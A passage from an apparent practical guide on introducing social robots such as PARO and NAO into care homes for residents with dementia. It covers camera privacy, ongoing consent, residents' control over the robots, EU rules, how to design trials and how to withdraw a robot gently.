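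Emilsson and colleagues relied on staff accounts and did not measure sleep or sedative use. The cameras made the night shift easier, which may have influenced what staff said about the residents. Residents had given written consent, but the researchers point out that someone with cognitive impairment may agree to a camera, forget, and later find it unpleasant.

The benefits and the unease also affect different people at different times. Night-time monitoring may help a resident who falls often or wakes easily, and staff can check whether it does by counting falls and disturbed nights. A conversational robot's camera is much harder to justify on the same grounds unless someone uses the pictures to keep residents safe. If the camera only helps the robot face the person speaking, the resident gives up some privacy for slightly better eye contact. She might still choose that, but she should not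 have to give up privacy for a safety benefit that does not exist.

### Judging residents who can't explain

Hardly any of this evidence comes from care-home residents with dementia describing how a robot's camera made them feel. The people in the surprise-party experiment lived independently. Staff spoke for the residents in the Swedish and British homes. Only four participants in the study of the planned emotion-reading robot had dementia, and all four lived independently when the study began. Seven of the 12 people with dementia whom Löbe and Petersen interviewed lived in nursing homes, but they were responding to a story. Most residents may well never think about the camera, or many may think about it but be unable to say so.

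Until someone asks residents whether they feel watched, staff can look for the behaviours that Caine and colleagues recorded. A resident may put a cardigan over the robot, turn it round, keep her back to it, or lower her voice or stop talking when it faces her. She may take her visitors elsewhere, or refuse to undress in a room where she used to undress willingly. All of these have other possible explanations; for example, a resident may put a cardigan over a robot cat to keep it warm.

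Staff can test the explanation by changing one thing at a time. If the resident relaxes when staff cover the lens but leave the robot where it is, the camera is probably the problem. If she relaxes only when they turn its face away, she may dislike the eyes. If she relaxes only once the robot leaves the room, the cause may be its size, sound or movement. Staff should repeat the comparison on another day.

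Dementia makes some people suspicious, and a robot with a camera can become part of a delusion. But a resident who says the robot is spying on her may be right, so staff should find out what it was recording before they write her remark down as a symptom.

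## Obtaining consent and leaving residents in control

Residents probably find a robot that moves, talks or watches easier to tolerate if they can send it away. Many can't do this without help, so staff have to keep checking whether residents want it there.

### Why a signature is not enough

Residents often have little control over when they get up, who washes them and whom they sit beside at lunch. A robot that visits uninvited takes away one more choice. Even if the robot does nothing frightening, a resident who can't prevent its visits may never quite relax. In *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, Berridge, Porwal and colleagues (2022) cite research in which people with dementia found it stressful to lose autonomy after their diagnosis, and suggest that having no control over the technology used to care for them may add to this stress. They were not writing about care-home robots,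 so it is unclear how much of a resident's distress comes from the robot and how much from being unable to refuse it.

The best practical guidance on consent comes from *Development of an ethical framework for the use of social robots* (Ware, Rigaud and colleagues, *BMC Geriatrics*, 2025), which is based on interviews with 20 professionals who had used robots in nursing homes and geriatric hospitals in and around Paris. The guidelines describe what experienced staff consider good practice, but Ware and colleagues did not interview residents or test whether the advice reduces distress.

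One psychologist explained that residents or their relatives agree to all of an institution's activities on admission. But a geriatrician said that consent means understanding the situation, considering the alternatives, making a choice and keeping to it over time. A signature on admission may meet none of these conditions. The home may not have had a robot then, nobody may have mentioned an alternative, a relative may have signed for the resident, and the resident may have changed their mind since.

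Many people with dementia can't give consent in this full sense. Staff can instead look for agreement (assent) or refusal (dissent) in the person's words or behaviour. In process consent, they check for both throughout every session.

### Process consent, step by step

Staff should start by explaining the robot honestly, and all the French professionals thought that this should include what it is and what it is for. One doctor tells older patients with cancer that changing their dressing may hurt, and that they can hold the robot while it happens. Remote-controlled robots such as NAO need more explanation, because many people think that NAO acts entirely by itself. Some professionals explain it by comparing it to a cordless phone. If the robot has a camera, staff should also say what it records. For a resident with dementia, a few short sentences are enough: "This is a robot seal. Some people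 like stroking it. Would you like to see it?"

The resident should first meet the robot at a distance, where she can see it but easily look away. She can watch someone else use it, as Mrs Zhang did. One French psychologist carries the robot under an arm, or places it on a seated resident, and watches how the resident reacts. Carrying it past her is a gentle introduction, but placing it on her is riskier because a frail resident then has to push it off to refuse.

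During the session, reaching for the robot or laughing suggests assent. Turning away, grimacing, shouting and the other signs of distress described earlier suggest dissent. A geriatrician told Ware and colleagues that "a slight disagreement is considered a lack of consent". This rule is sensible because continuing a session that a resident hates frightens her and teaches her that refusing doesn't work. If staff stop a session she was enjoying, she loses only a few minutes and can have the robot back the next day.

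Another doctor warned that taking a robot away can also trigger intense anxiety or crying, particularly in people with psychotic disorders. Staff should remove the robot at once if a resident wants it gone, and stay with her. If she is enjoying it, they can tell her that the session is nearly over and let her hand it back. The cancer doctor leaves the robot with the patient for a while after treatment.

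Staff need to ask again next time, whatever the answer was. An activity leader described people who refused angrily, asking whether staff took them for fools, but later came back to see what the group was doing. Ware and colleagues report that professionals try several times but don't insist if someone refuses every time. The researchers don't say how many attempts are too many. Moyle's team warned that trying to involve uninterested residents can increase agitation, so after a clear refusal, one more offer on another day is probably enough. Staff can then wait for the resident to show interest.

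### Residents who can't speak for themselves

In *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, Hung and colleagues describe using process consent in two Canadian projects. The PARO project had ten participants, all with dementia, including three in a late stage. The Lovot project had 36 participants. Sessions lasted 5 to 30 minutes, and staff or researchers were always present. The paper describes both projects as care-home research, but it cites an earlier PARO publication whose title refers to a hospital study, so some of the ten participants may have been hospital patients.

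Mr Lee, a resident with advanced dementia, could not sign a consent form and had no relative or close contact who could decide for him, so the usual research rules would have excluded him. A care aide noticed that he smiled and leaned forward when he saw other people with the robot, remembered that he enjoyed touching things, and argued for including him. During the sessions, staff and a researcher watched for signs that he was withdrawing or turning away.

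Hung and colleagues argue that excluding people like Mr Lee is unfair because it denies them a possible benefit and makes research less relevant to them. The argument about benefit is the weaker of the two, because the trials do not show that a robot would probably have helped him. The argument about research is stronger because if a study leaves out everyone who can't sign a consent form, a home can't use it to learn how a robot affects the residents whose distress is hardest to recognise.

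The main argument for excluding Mr Lee is that nobody knew what his smile meant. He may have been smiling at the people, not at the robot. Hung and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misinterpretation, and cite a review which found that communicating through touch, movement and gestures can lead to it. The aide who interpreted his behaviour was also arguing for his participation, and someone in that position may see what they hope to see.

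It is also unclear who formally agreed on Mr Lee's behalf. According to the paper's ethics statement, guardians or next of kin gave written consent, but he had no family. The paper also does not report how often anyone showed dissent or how often staff stopped a session. His case illustrates how process consent can work, but not how reliably staff interpret residents' reactions.

Homes that use robots outside research may have no formal rule about whom to exclude. They may make the mistake of giving a robot to a silent resident because he doesn't object, or of never offering him one to avoid the problem. Dacunha, Ware and colleagues, writing about the same French project, note that ethical worries can discourage professionals from using robots at all. Asking for volunteers does not solve the problem either, because someone like Mr Lee may be unable to volunteer. *A Robot-Mediated Activity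 Using the Nao Robot to Promote COVID-19 Precautionary Measures*, a study at two French geriatric hospitals, had no exclusion criteria and required only that people volunteer.

Including a resident who cannot give informed consent is reasonable if the sessions are short, someone stays with him throughout, and any dissent ends the session. The person interpreting his behaviour should know him well and have no stake in the robot's success. Their notes should record what he did ("reached for it twice, then looked at the door") rather than an interpretation such as "enjoyed it". The home also needs to find out who can legally decide for him, which depends on the country.

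### Willingness or resignation

German care staff feared that residents might accept robots because they felt too weak to refuse. Residents also have good reason to agree when the person offering the robot is someone they rely on for personal care, such as help using the toilet.

Staff will miss a lack of consent if they look only for protest. One French activity leader said that if people don't scream, cry or try to leave, "then maybe there's something we can build on". A resigned or drowsy resident would also pass this test.

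A willing resident usually does something unprompted, such as talking to the robot, moving closer or asking where it has gone. A resigned resident may stroke it when told to and stop when the carer stops encouraging her. She may leave her hand where the carer put it, or keep looking at the carer to check that she is doing the right thing.

Staff can look for the difference in several ways:

- Stop encouraging her for a minute and see whether she carries on.
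- Put the robot within reach instead of on her lap.
- Offer a choice between the robot and a cup of tea with the same carer, in case what she wants is company.
- Ask someone who doesn't provide her personal care to make the offer.
- Consider whether she ever refuses anything. Agreement means more from a resident who regularly turns down bingo.

These common-sense checks have not been validated. A resident who doesn't initiate contact with the robot may be resigned to it, but she may also enjoy it and be unable to reach for it because of Parkinson's disease or advanced dementia. Her lack of initiative is therefore a reason to ask someone who knows her.

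### Entering rooms, searching for residents and persuading them

A robot that approaches residents by itself makes refusal harder. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, studied plans for a robot that would find nursing-home residents, remind them about therapy and walk them to it. They consulted five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Three residents also watched a real robot demonstrate what it might do, but none of the participants had lived with one.

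The residents were generally willing to let the robot into their rooms, but they disagreed about how it should enter. One wanted it to knock, come in so that she could see who was there, and explain why it had come. Another said it should not enter without permission. Waiting for permission at every door is safer, because it delays the first resident by only a few seconds, whereas entering after a knock would take away the second resident's control over his only private space. Silence shouldn't count as permission, because the resident may be asleep, hard of hearing or on the toilet. If nobody answers, the robot should leave and alert staff.

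While searching for one resident, a robot passes others. The residents did not mind it overtaking them in the corridor, but they wanted it to pass on their left, adjust its speed and give a signal. If it searches bedrooms too, it may disturb several people who have no appointment. Staff can avoid this by telling it where to find the resident it is looking for.

Some residents wanted less contact with the robot than planned. One did not want to deal with it every day. Two preferred to return from therapy alone, one because they did not like telling a robot where to go and the other because they did not want to burden it. A caregiver objected that some residents can't judge the danger of walking back alone. That is a good reason to offer those residents a human escort, but not to make them accept the robot. Residents who refuse a robot should always have another way to get the help it was meant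 to provide.

Everyone agreed that the resident should have the final say about attending therapy, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage her before accepting a refusal. Two of the three relatives thought the robot should have some authority, because residents might not follow it otherwise. That authority could make resignation more likely, since a resident who finds it hard to refuse a carer may also find it hard to refuse an authoritative robot.

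Therapists said they try to persuade a reluctant resident at least twice, but one doubted whether a robot could tell when to stop. There may be a medical reason to ask twice about therapy, but there is none for a singing robot, so a resident who refuses it should not be asked again that day.

Staff also wanted the robot to tell them when someone refused therapy. This would let them find out why, but Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents may feel watched if a robot passes on information about their condition without their consent.

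### People who never agreed

In *Care partner experience with telepresence robots in long-term care during COVID-19 pandemic*, residents and the relatives or friends who called them gave written consent. The robots showed live video and could not record or store anything. These precautions do less to protect a roommate, who may be getting dressed behind the resident. She can ask a visitor to step outside, but she may not realise that someone is looking through the robot. Staff should ask her permission before each call, turn the robot away from her bed, or hold the call in another room.

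Visitors and absent relatives can lose privacy too. All three relatives in Zhong and Schmiedel's study disliked the idea of giving the robot information about the family to use in conversation. A home that wants a robot to ask about a resident's grandchildren should check with the family as well as the resident. One French nursing home held a meeting to introduce its robot to families before using it. This is a good way to inform visitors, but the home still needs the resident's own consent, even if the family approves.

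Consent is harder to obtain in shared lounges. For *The expected benefits of using social robots*, Balalic, Sanderman and colleagues (2026) held discussions with 24 professionals at three Dutch nursing homes. The professionals pointed out that residents who live in a group have different needs, so one robot can't serve everyone. Holding the session in another room, at a time everyone knows beforehand, is fairer than taking a vote, since five residents who enjoy the robot could outvote a sixth and drive her out of her own living room. If there is no other room, staff can choose an hour when that resident is usually elsewhere.

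The French professionals preferred adding a robot to an existing group because they already knew how to run the activity. But a resident who has enjoyed the Tuesday singing group for years then has to accept the robot or give up the singing. *What helps, what hinders* reports focus groups about using a robot in group therapy for people with dementia, where participants said that taking part should be voluntary and that those who refuse should be respected. A home can respect a refusal by keeping some sessions free of robots, or by bringing the robot in for the last ten minutes so that people can leave without missing much.

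### Controls that a frail resident can use

In June 2020, Berridge and colleagues asked 825 Americans about ways of controlling technology that might monitor them at home. The share who considered each option very or extremely important was:

- 94% for pausing the technology when they wanted privacy;
- 88% for controlling when a "video chat on wheels" was turned on;
- 84% for trying a technology before deciding to keep it;
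- 76% for occasional reminders of what information it collected;
- 67% for having their main supporter check whether they had changed their mind.

The survey asked about monitoring technology rather than care-home robots, and the researchers excluded the two respondents who lived in assisted living. Participants were 64 on average, and most had a university degree. They rated each option separately and didn't have to give up anything for it, so high ratings were easy to give. The results are good evidence that people want control, but not of which controls a care home should pay for first.

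The least popular option is the closest to process consent, but process consent can still matter in a care home. Most respondents could probably remember what they had agreed to and raise the subject themselves, whereas a resident with dementia may need someone else to ask.

A control is useful to a resident only if she can operate it from where she usually sits or lies.

| Control | What the resident must do | Can a frail resident use it? |
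|---|---|---|
| Off switch or pause button | Reach the robot, find the button and press it | Only if the button is easy to find and the robot is close |
| Camera cover | Reach the lens and cover it | Sometimes, but the microphone may still be on |
| "Go away" command | Remember the words and say them clearly | Only if the robot reliably understands her |
| Robot-free room | Stay there, or get there | Yes in her own bedroom, if staff enforce the rule |
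| Robot-free hours | Nothing | Yes, if staff ask her which hours she wants |

Controls that require less of residents rely more on staff, so a home needs both rules that protect residents who can't act and a way for the others to stop the robot themselves. Staff can ask each resident to try stopping it from her usual chair, preferably late in the day when she is tired. If she can't, they shouldn't leave her alone with a robot that moves or talks by itself. A call bell is a poor substitute because staff may be busy with someone else when she rings, as the Dutch professionals described.

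Berridge and colleagues report that some companies resist adding a pause function because older people might forget to turn the device back on. They suggest a timer that restarts the device, with a signal beforehand. This could work for a sensor at home, but a robot in a care home might start moving again just after a resident had stopped it. A member of staff should restart the robot instead, after asking the resident.

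Telepresence calls need a separate control. Experts cited by Berridge and colleagues considered it an extreme violation of privacy if a person could not accept or decline a call on a roaming robot. But automatic answering helps people who can't operate a button. A reasonable compromise is to keep the camera off until the resident accepts, or until someone beside her has asked and seen that she is willing. If nobody answers, the call should end. Between calls, staff can keep the robot outside her room.

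### When a robot gives a resident more control

A robot might also make residents less dependent on staff. Balalic and colleagues asked the Dutch professionals what they could do with Maatje, a 25-centimetre humanoid robot that gives spoken reminders. One nurse imagined a resident asking the robot when his catheter was due for replacement instead of asking a carer every day, and thought this would give him "more control over his care process". Others said that if they mention the afternoon bingo at seven in the morning, residents forget it. A reminder half an hour beforehand could let residents get ready and go by themselves.

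The professionals expected these effects, but the study did not measure them. The researchers had shown the professionals the robot partly to convince them it could help, and nobody asked the residents. The professionals also expected unannounced messages to be unsuitable for people very sensitive to unexpected sounds, and thought people with severe dementia might misunderstand them. Reminders are therefore most promising for residents who can still do the task but forget when to do it.

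Some of the other suggestions would give staff more control instead. One professional wanted the robot to wake residents who slept too much during the day. Another liked the idea of it telling residents who walked the corridor at night to go back to sleep, which would save staff the trip. But a resident in the corridor may be looking for the toilet, and a robot that sends her back to bed makes her less able to decide for herself. A reminder increases a resident's control if she chose it, can silence it and can ignore it without consequences.

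## Running a trial period and deciding whether the robot stays

Residents can refuse individual sessions with a robot, but someone has to decide whether the home keeps it. A trial period helps only if staff agree beforehand what they will record and what would make them end the trial. The home can also ask the supplier for evidence before the trial, though the law requires less evidence than a buyer might expect.

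### What to ask the supplier

From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) will require companies that make machinery for the EU market to reduce discomfort and psychological stress for the "operator" to the minimum possible. An operator is anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. This includes a care worker who sets up the robot and might include a resident who strokes it, but it does not include a resident who only sits in the same lounge.

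The other requirement obliges makers to adapt their prevention of psychological stress to people who interact with the machine or share a space with it, not only to operators. But it appears in a clause on moving parts, so it is unclear whether it covers stress caused by a robot's voice, stare or camera.

Makers must also assess the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and tell buyers which ones remain. A home can ask what the assessment found about people who don't understand what the robot is. The regulation doesn't set a limit on stress or prescribe a test for it. Robots already on the EU market under the old rules can stay on sale. Some information technology equipment is exempt, which might include a telepresence robot that is little more than a tablet on a stand.

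The international safety standard for such robots is ISO 13482. In mid-2026 the current edition was still the one from 2014, which counts stress among the hazards of personal care robots. Its planned replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. The draft's published summary mentions physical contact but not mental stress, and it excludes medical applications. If a supplier claims to meet the standard, the home should ask which edition, and how and on whom the company tested for mental stress.

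The EU's AI Act has separate rules on emotion recognition. SpringLex's *Article 50 Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* reproduces the Act's definition, which covers AI that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that this includes concluding that a person is happy, but not merely detecting a smile. A robot that guesses a resident's mood only from a transcript of her words may therefore fall outside these rules.

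Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* explains that the ban stops a call centre from tracking its employees' emotions, but not its customers'. By the same reasoning, a care robot could probably read a resident's emotions but not those of the care worker beside her. The home should ask how the robot distinguishes residents from staff.

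Since 2 August 2026, homes that use emotion recognition have also had to tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires them to do so clearly and accessibly, no later than the first exposure. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* notes that they can do this in writing, with an icon or aloud. They don't have to explain the purpose, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A resident with dementia may forget the notice within minutes, and this duty to inform her does not give her a right to refuse.

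Stricter rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes emotion recognition, were due to start on the same day, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027. If a supplier has sold even one robot of a given model by then, later robots of that model will be exempt until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, which may matter to a council-run home. In other homes, a robot bought in 2027 may never have to meet these rules.

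Privacy law applies whether or not the robot reads emotions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a home needs a legal basis for recording residents, must tell them what it collects and should collect no more than it needs. Health data and face data that identifies someone have extra protection. If the risks are likely to be high, the home must assess them before it starts. UK law imposes largely the same duties.

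The United States has no equivalent federal law. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, protects medical information in most nursing homes, and homes that take Medicare or Medicaid must respect residents' personal privacy. In assisted living, privacy rules depend largely on state law. A home in any of these places can ask for a written list of what the robot collects, who receives it and when they delete it. But data protection law won't help a resident who feels watched by a robot that records nothing.

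### Setting up the trial

The way staff offer a robot can affect a trial's result as much as the robot itself. In *Ambiguous animals, ambivalent carers and arbitrary care collectives*, Ahlin and Mann (2025) describe a PARO robot in an Austrian hospital's dialysis unit. The unit's psychologist asked the head nurse to offer it to patients. The head nurse objected to it on ethical grounds and offered it as a joke. One patient joked back and declined, but his refusal was weak evidence of how he would have responded to a serious offer. Care home staff should settle such disagreements before the trial and agree on a neutral way to offer the robot.

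An eight-week plan could work as follows. It is a suggestion, not a tested protocol.

In the first week, a carer visits each resident at the planned session times without the robot and notes any distress. This gives the home a baseline that includes the effect of the carer's company. From week 2 to week 5, the carer brings the robot two or three times a week, for five minutes at first and later for up to 15. The carer stays throughout and checks for consent each time. In week 6, the carer visits without the robot again to see who misses it and who seems relieved. In the last two weeks, staff use the robot as they intend to use it permanently, including on evenings and weekends if planned, while someone observes.

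Staff should record every time they offer the robot, even if no session follows. Otherwise, the residents who dislike the robot most will have the fewest records. Each entry should include who offered the robot, how the resident responded and the details of any distress. "Refused", "asleep" and "out with her daughter" need separate codes. Rating scales can show slower changes, but they can't replace this record.

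Any carer should be able to end a session. One named person, with a deputy on each shift, should be able to stop the whole trial without asking the manager. That person should not have chosen the robot or raised the money for it.

The home should also set its stopping rules before the first session, because it is tempting to make excuses for a robot once someone has paid for it. The thresholds below are a starting point.

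| What happens | What staff do |
|---|---|
| A resident refuses or turns away | End the session, offer once more on another day, then wait for her to show interest |
| She shows mild distress in two sessions | End her part in the trial |
| She screams, tries to escape, or stays upset after the robot has gone | End her part at once, and check on her that evening and the next day |
| The robot fails to stop, corners someone or enters a bedroom uninvited | Stop the whole trial until staff have tested a repair without residents |
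| The same feature distresses two residents | Pause the trial and change the feature, or end the trial if nobody can change it |
| Staff can't supervise or record one session in ten | Pause the trial until they can |

### How many residents a trial needs

Suppose the robot would distress one resident in ten. Each resident then has a 90% chance of being unaffected, so the chance that a trial with 10 residents includes nobody who would be distressed is:

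0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

About a third of such trials would miss the problem. The chance of missing it is still 5.2% with 28 residents and falls to 4.7% with 29. The rule of three comes from the same formula.

| Residents in the trial | Missed if 1 in 5 would be distressed | Missed if 1 in 10 | Missed if 1 in 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% |
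| 29 | 0.2% | 5% | 23% |

These figures hold only if staff notice every affected resident. If they notice only half, the home would need 59 residents instead of 29 to detect a rate of one in ten.

More sessions help if affected residents react only some of the time. Suppose each of them reacts in one session out of four. With 10 residents, the trial would miss the problem 78% of the time after one session each, 49% after four and 39% after eight. The chance of missing it can't fall below 35% however many sessions staff hold, because the group may not include an affected resident.

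The same numbers affect the rule about two residents. If one in ten residents would be distressed, a trial with 10 residents has only a 26% chance of including two or more of them. In a small home, staff should therefore review the robot's settings for everyone after even one severe reaction.

### What a small home can do instead

If a home has only ten residents and all ten take part, the 35% figure doesn't apply to them because nobody was left out of the trial. Staff can still overlook distress, and distress can still develop later. The figure applies when the home uses the result to predict how other people will react, such as residents who didn't take part or who move in next year.

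A small home can therefore treat each resident as a separate trial, and start a new one with every newcomer. It needs to know whether the robot upsets each person living there, not what share of residents it would upset.

When a resident shows mild signs that could have another cause, staff can compare days with and without the robot. They draw lots to choose three days out of six on which the carer brings the robot, and the carer visits without it on the other three. If the resident is restless on exactly three days, and those are the three robot days, the probability of that match by chance alone is 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose the days. Ideally, the person judging restlessness sees the resident only after the visit and doesn't know whether the robot came. Staff shouldn't use this test with a resident who was clearly frightened, because they would have to frighten the resident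 again to complete it.

Small homes can also pool their records. If a problem affects one resident in ten, three homes with ten residents each would together miss it only about 4% of the time, provided they used the same robot, settings and definitions of distress. The chance of missing it would be somewhat higher in practice, because residents of the same home share staff and routines and may react alike. The homes should count everyone they offered the robot to, since the people who volunteer are probably the least likely to be upset by it.

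### Problems that appear later

After the research ended, staff in Canada left PARO with residents unsupervised, a use the project had not tested. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* reports no safety concerns, which is only mildly reassuring because there was no structured oversight. Hung and colleagues warn that a robot can become a passive substitute for company in understaffed homes, and that residents who can't speak up for themselves may lose the most human contact.

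A home's decision to keep a robot should therefore state the conditions, such as "PARO, for up to 15 minutes, with a carer in the room". If the home wants to leave residents alone with a robot pet, it should test that separately. During that test, an observer can sit out of the resident's direct view, and only residents who can push the pet away or leave should take part. The named person can make unannounced checks after the trial, because busy staff may gradually let 15-minute sessions run all afternoon.

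There is little good evidence on how long residents stay interested in a social robot. A short trial may mostly record curiosity, and it can miss irritation that takes time to build. A two-week trial would have missed the anger that Australian residents showed with PARO in week 5. Staff can harm a resident who has lost interest if they remember her early delight and keep pressing the robot on her, though losing interest is harmless in itself. Their records can show this if they note whether she reached for the robot herself or needed encouragement.

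A robot pet that stops moving may look dead to a resident. Staff should check the battery before each session and take a faulty pet away calmly, instead of shaking it or opening it up in front of the resident. Charging can also confuse people, so it is better to charge the robot out of sight. PARO's charger plugs into its mouth, and one nurse in the Austrian unit mistook the charger for a baby's dummy.

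Infection control can also interrupt use. Before a patient could have Stella, nurses tested the patient for antibiotic-resistant bacteria, waited for the result, disinfected the robot and put an extra sheet under it. A care home may not need all these steps, but an outbreak could suddenly stop residents from sharing the robot. Staff should decide beforehand what to offer a resident who depends on it if that happens.

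Sharing a robot pet can make residents jealous or possessive, as it did in Cornwall. Giving each resident a fixed time with it is fairer than leaving it in the lounge for whoever picks it up first. A second pet may solve the problem cheaply if it is a Joy for All cat, but a PARO is expensive. Some residents will also notice that the new cat isn't the one they are used to.

A resident can love the robot without being unwell, but her attachment becomes a problem when she skips meals to stay with it, turns visitors away, sleeps badly because she is worried about it, or panics when someone else holds it. Staff can then shorten the sessions and arrange other company for her. If they only cut her time with the robot, she may become more anxious about losing it.

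Other people's disapproval can also end an attachment. Frau Hermann, a 75-year-old dialysis patient who did not have dementia, brushed Stella's fur during treatment and said she had fallen in love with its eyes. Less than a week later, she told staff she was embarrassed and no longer wanted it. A nurse said other patients had been shaking their heads.

Five years later, a doctor recalled that Frau Hermann's new boyfriend had told her she wasn't a baby any more. Ahlin and Mann count both him and the other patients as influences. The doctor thought the boyfriend had come into Frau Hermann's life in the autumn of the year of the fieldwork. If the doctor meant autumn 2017, the boyfriend arrived too late to explain a refusal in March of that year. But the fieldwork had begun in 2016, so the doctor may have meant that autumn.

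When the nurses heard that a resident had refused the robot, they expressed regret but did not discuss her decision further. If staff had recorded only her refusal, it would have seemed that she disliked the robot. Staff should accept such a refusal, then ask the resident privately whether she would like to have the robot somewhere other people can't see it.

### Taking the robot away

There is very little direct evidence on grief after a home removes a robot. One of the French doctors warns that taking a robot away can cause distress, as do Leineweber and colleagues, but they don't say how many residents grieve or for how long. Hung and colleagues do not describe how residents reacted when the researchers took PARO back.

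Residents may grieve when a robot is taken away, even though evidence on this is lacking. A resident who talks to a robot cat every evening loses a routine and something to hold, and perhaps also visits from the carer who brought it. Staff can continue those visits without the robot.

Staff should plan for the robot's removal before the trial starts. If the robot is on loan, they should tell residents at the first meeting and remind them later, for example by saying "The seal is visiting us until Easter." A home that could never afford a PARO should think carefully before lending one to a lonely resident for three months. It could try a cheaper robot pet that the resident can keep if she becomes attached to it.

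If the robot frightens someone, staff should remove it from her at once. For a resident who enjoys it, a gradual ending over about a month seems kinder:

- In the first week, keep the usual visits but shorten the time with the robot.
- In the second, bring the robot to every other visit, and offer something else she likes at the rest.
- In the third, bring it once and let her hand it back herself.
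- In the fourth, visit at the usual times without it.

Staff can go back a step if a resident becomes distressed. For some residents, a soft toy or the robot pet switched off may be enough. But a pet that no longer responds could upset someone who thinks it is alive, so staff should try this while the working pet is still available.

A resident who remembers the robot may want a formal goodbye, but for one who has already stopped looking for it, a farewell would only remind her of the loss. Asking every morning whether she misses it would do the same. If she asks about the robot, staff can tell her truthfully that it has gone to another home and then talk about what she liked. They should watch her sleep, appetite and any searching for at least two weeks, and let her have a robot again if she keeps looking for it.

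### Deciding whether it stays

When most residents benefit from a robot seal but one is terrified of it, the home can keep it only if staff can protect her from it completely. They should first find out what frightens her, since she may be afraid only of its cry. If muting the robot doesn't help, they can use it in another room, at set times, with the door closed.

This takes little away from the other residents, because they can still have their sessions. A robot that roams the corridors has to stop roaming. If she still hears it through the wall and grows anxious before each session, or if there is no other room, the robot should go, because she can't move out of her home to avoid it. Staff can look for other ways to provide the enjoyment the other residents get from it.

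If nobody objects to the robot but nobody engages with it, the lack of complaints isn't a reason to keep it. The robot may be too quiet or too heavy, or staff may be bringing it when residents are sleepy. Staff can change one of these things and extend the trial by two weeks. They should also look again at the residents who "accepted" the robot, because some may have been resigned to it.

If nothing changes for residents during the trial, the home should return the robot. Visiting ten residents for 15 minutes each, three times a week, takes seven and a half hours of staff time. Residents might prefer the same visits without a robot, and the baseline week will have given some idea of whether they do.

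If staff like the robot but residents avoid it, the residents' behaviour should decide whether it stays. If people leave the lounge when the robot arrives, or take a longer way to the dining room, staff should treat this as refusal even if nobody has complained. Staff may have good reasons for liking the robot. It may cheer them up on a hard shift, or keep one resident occupied while they wash another. But keeping a resident occupied benefits residents only if the one left with the robot wants to be there.

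Before removing the robot, staff can check whether residents are avoiding the robot itself or the noisy group activity around it. A few quiet sessions with one resident at a time should make this clearer. If residents still avoid it, the robot could move to the staff room, where the people who enjoy it can keep it outside the residents' living space.
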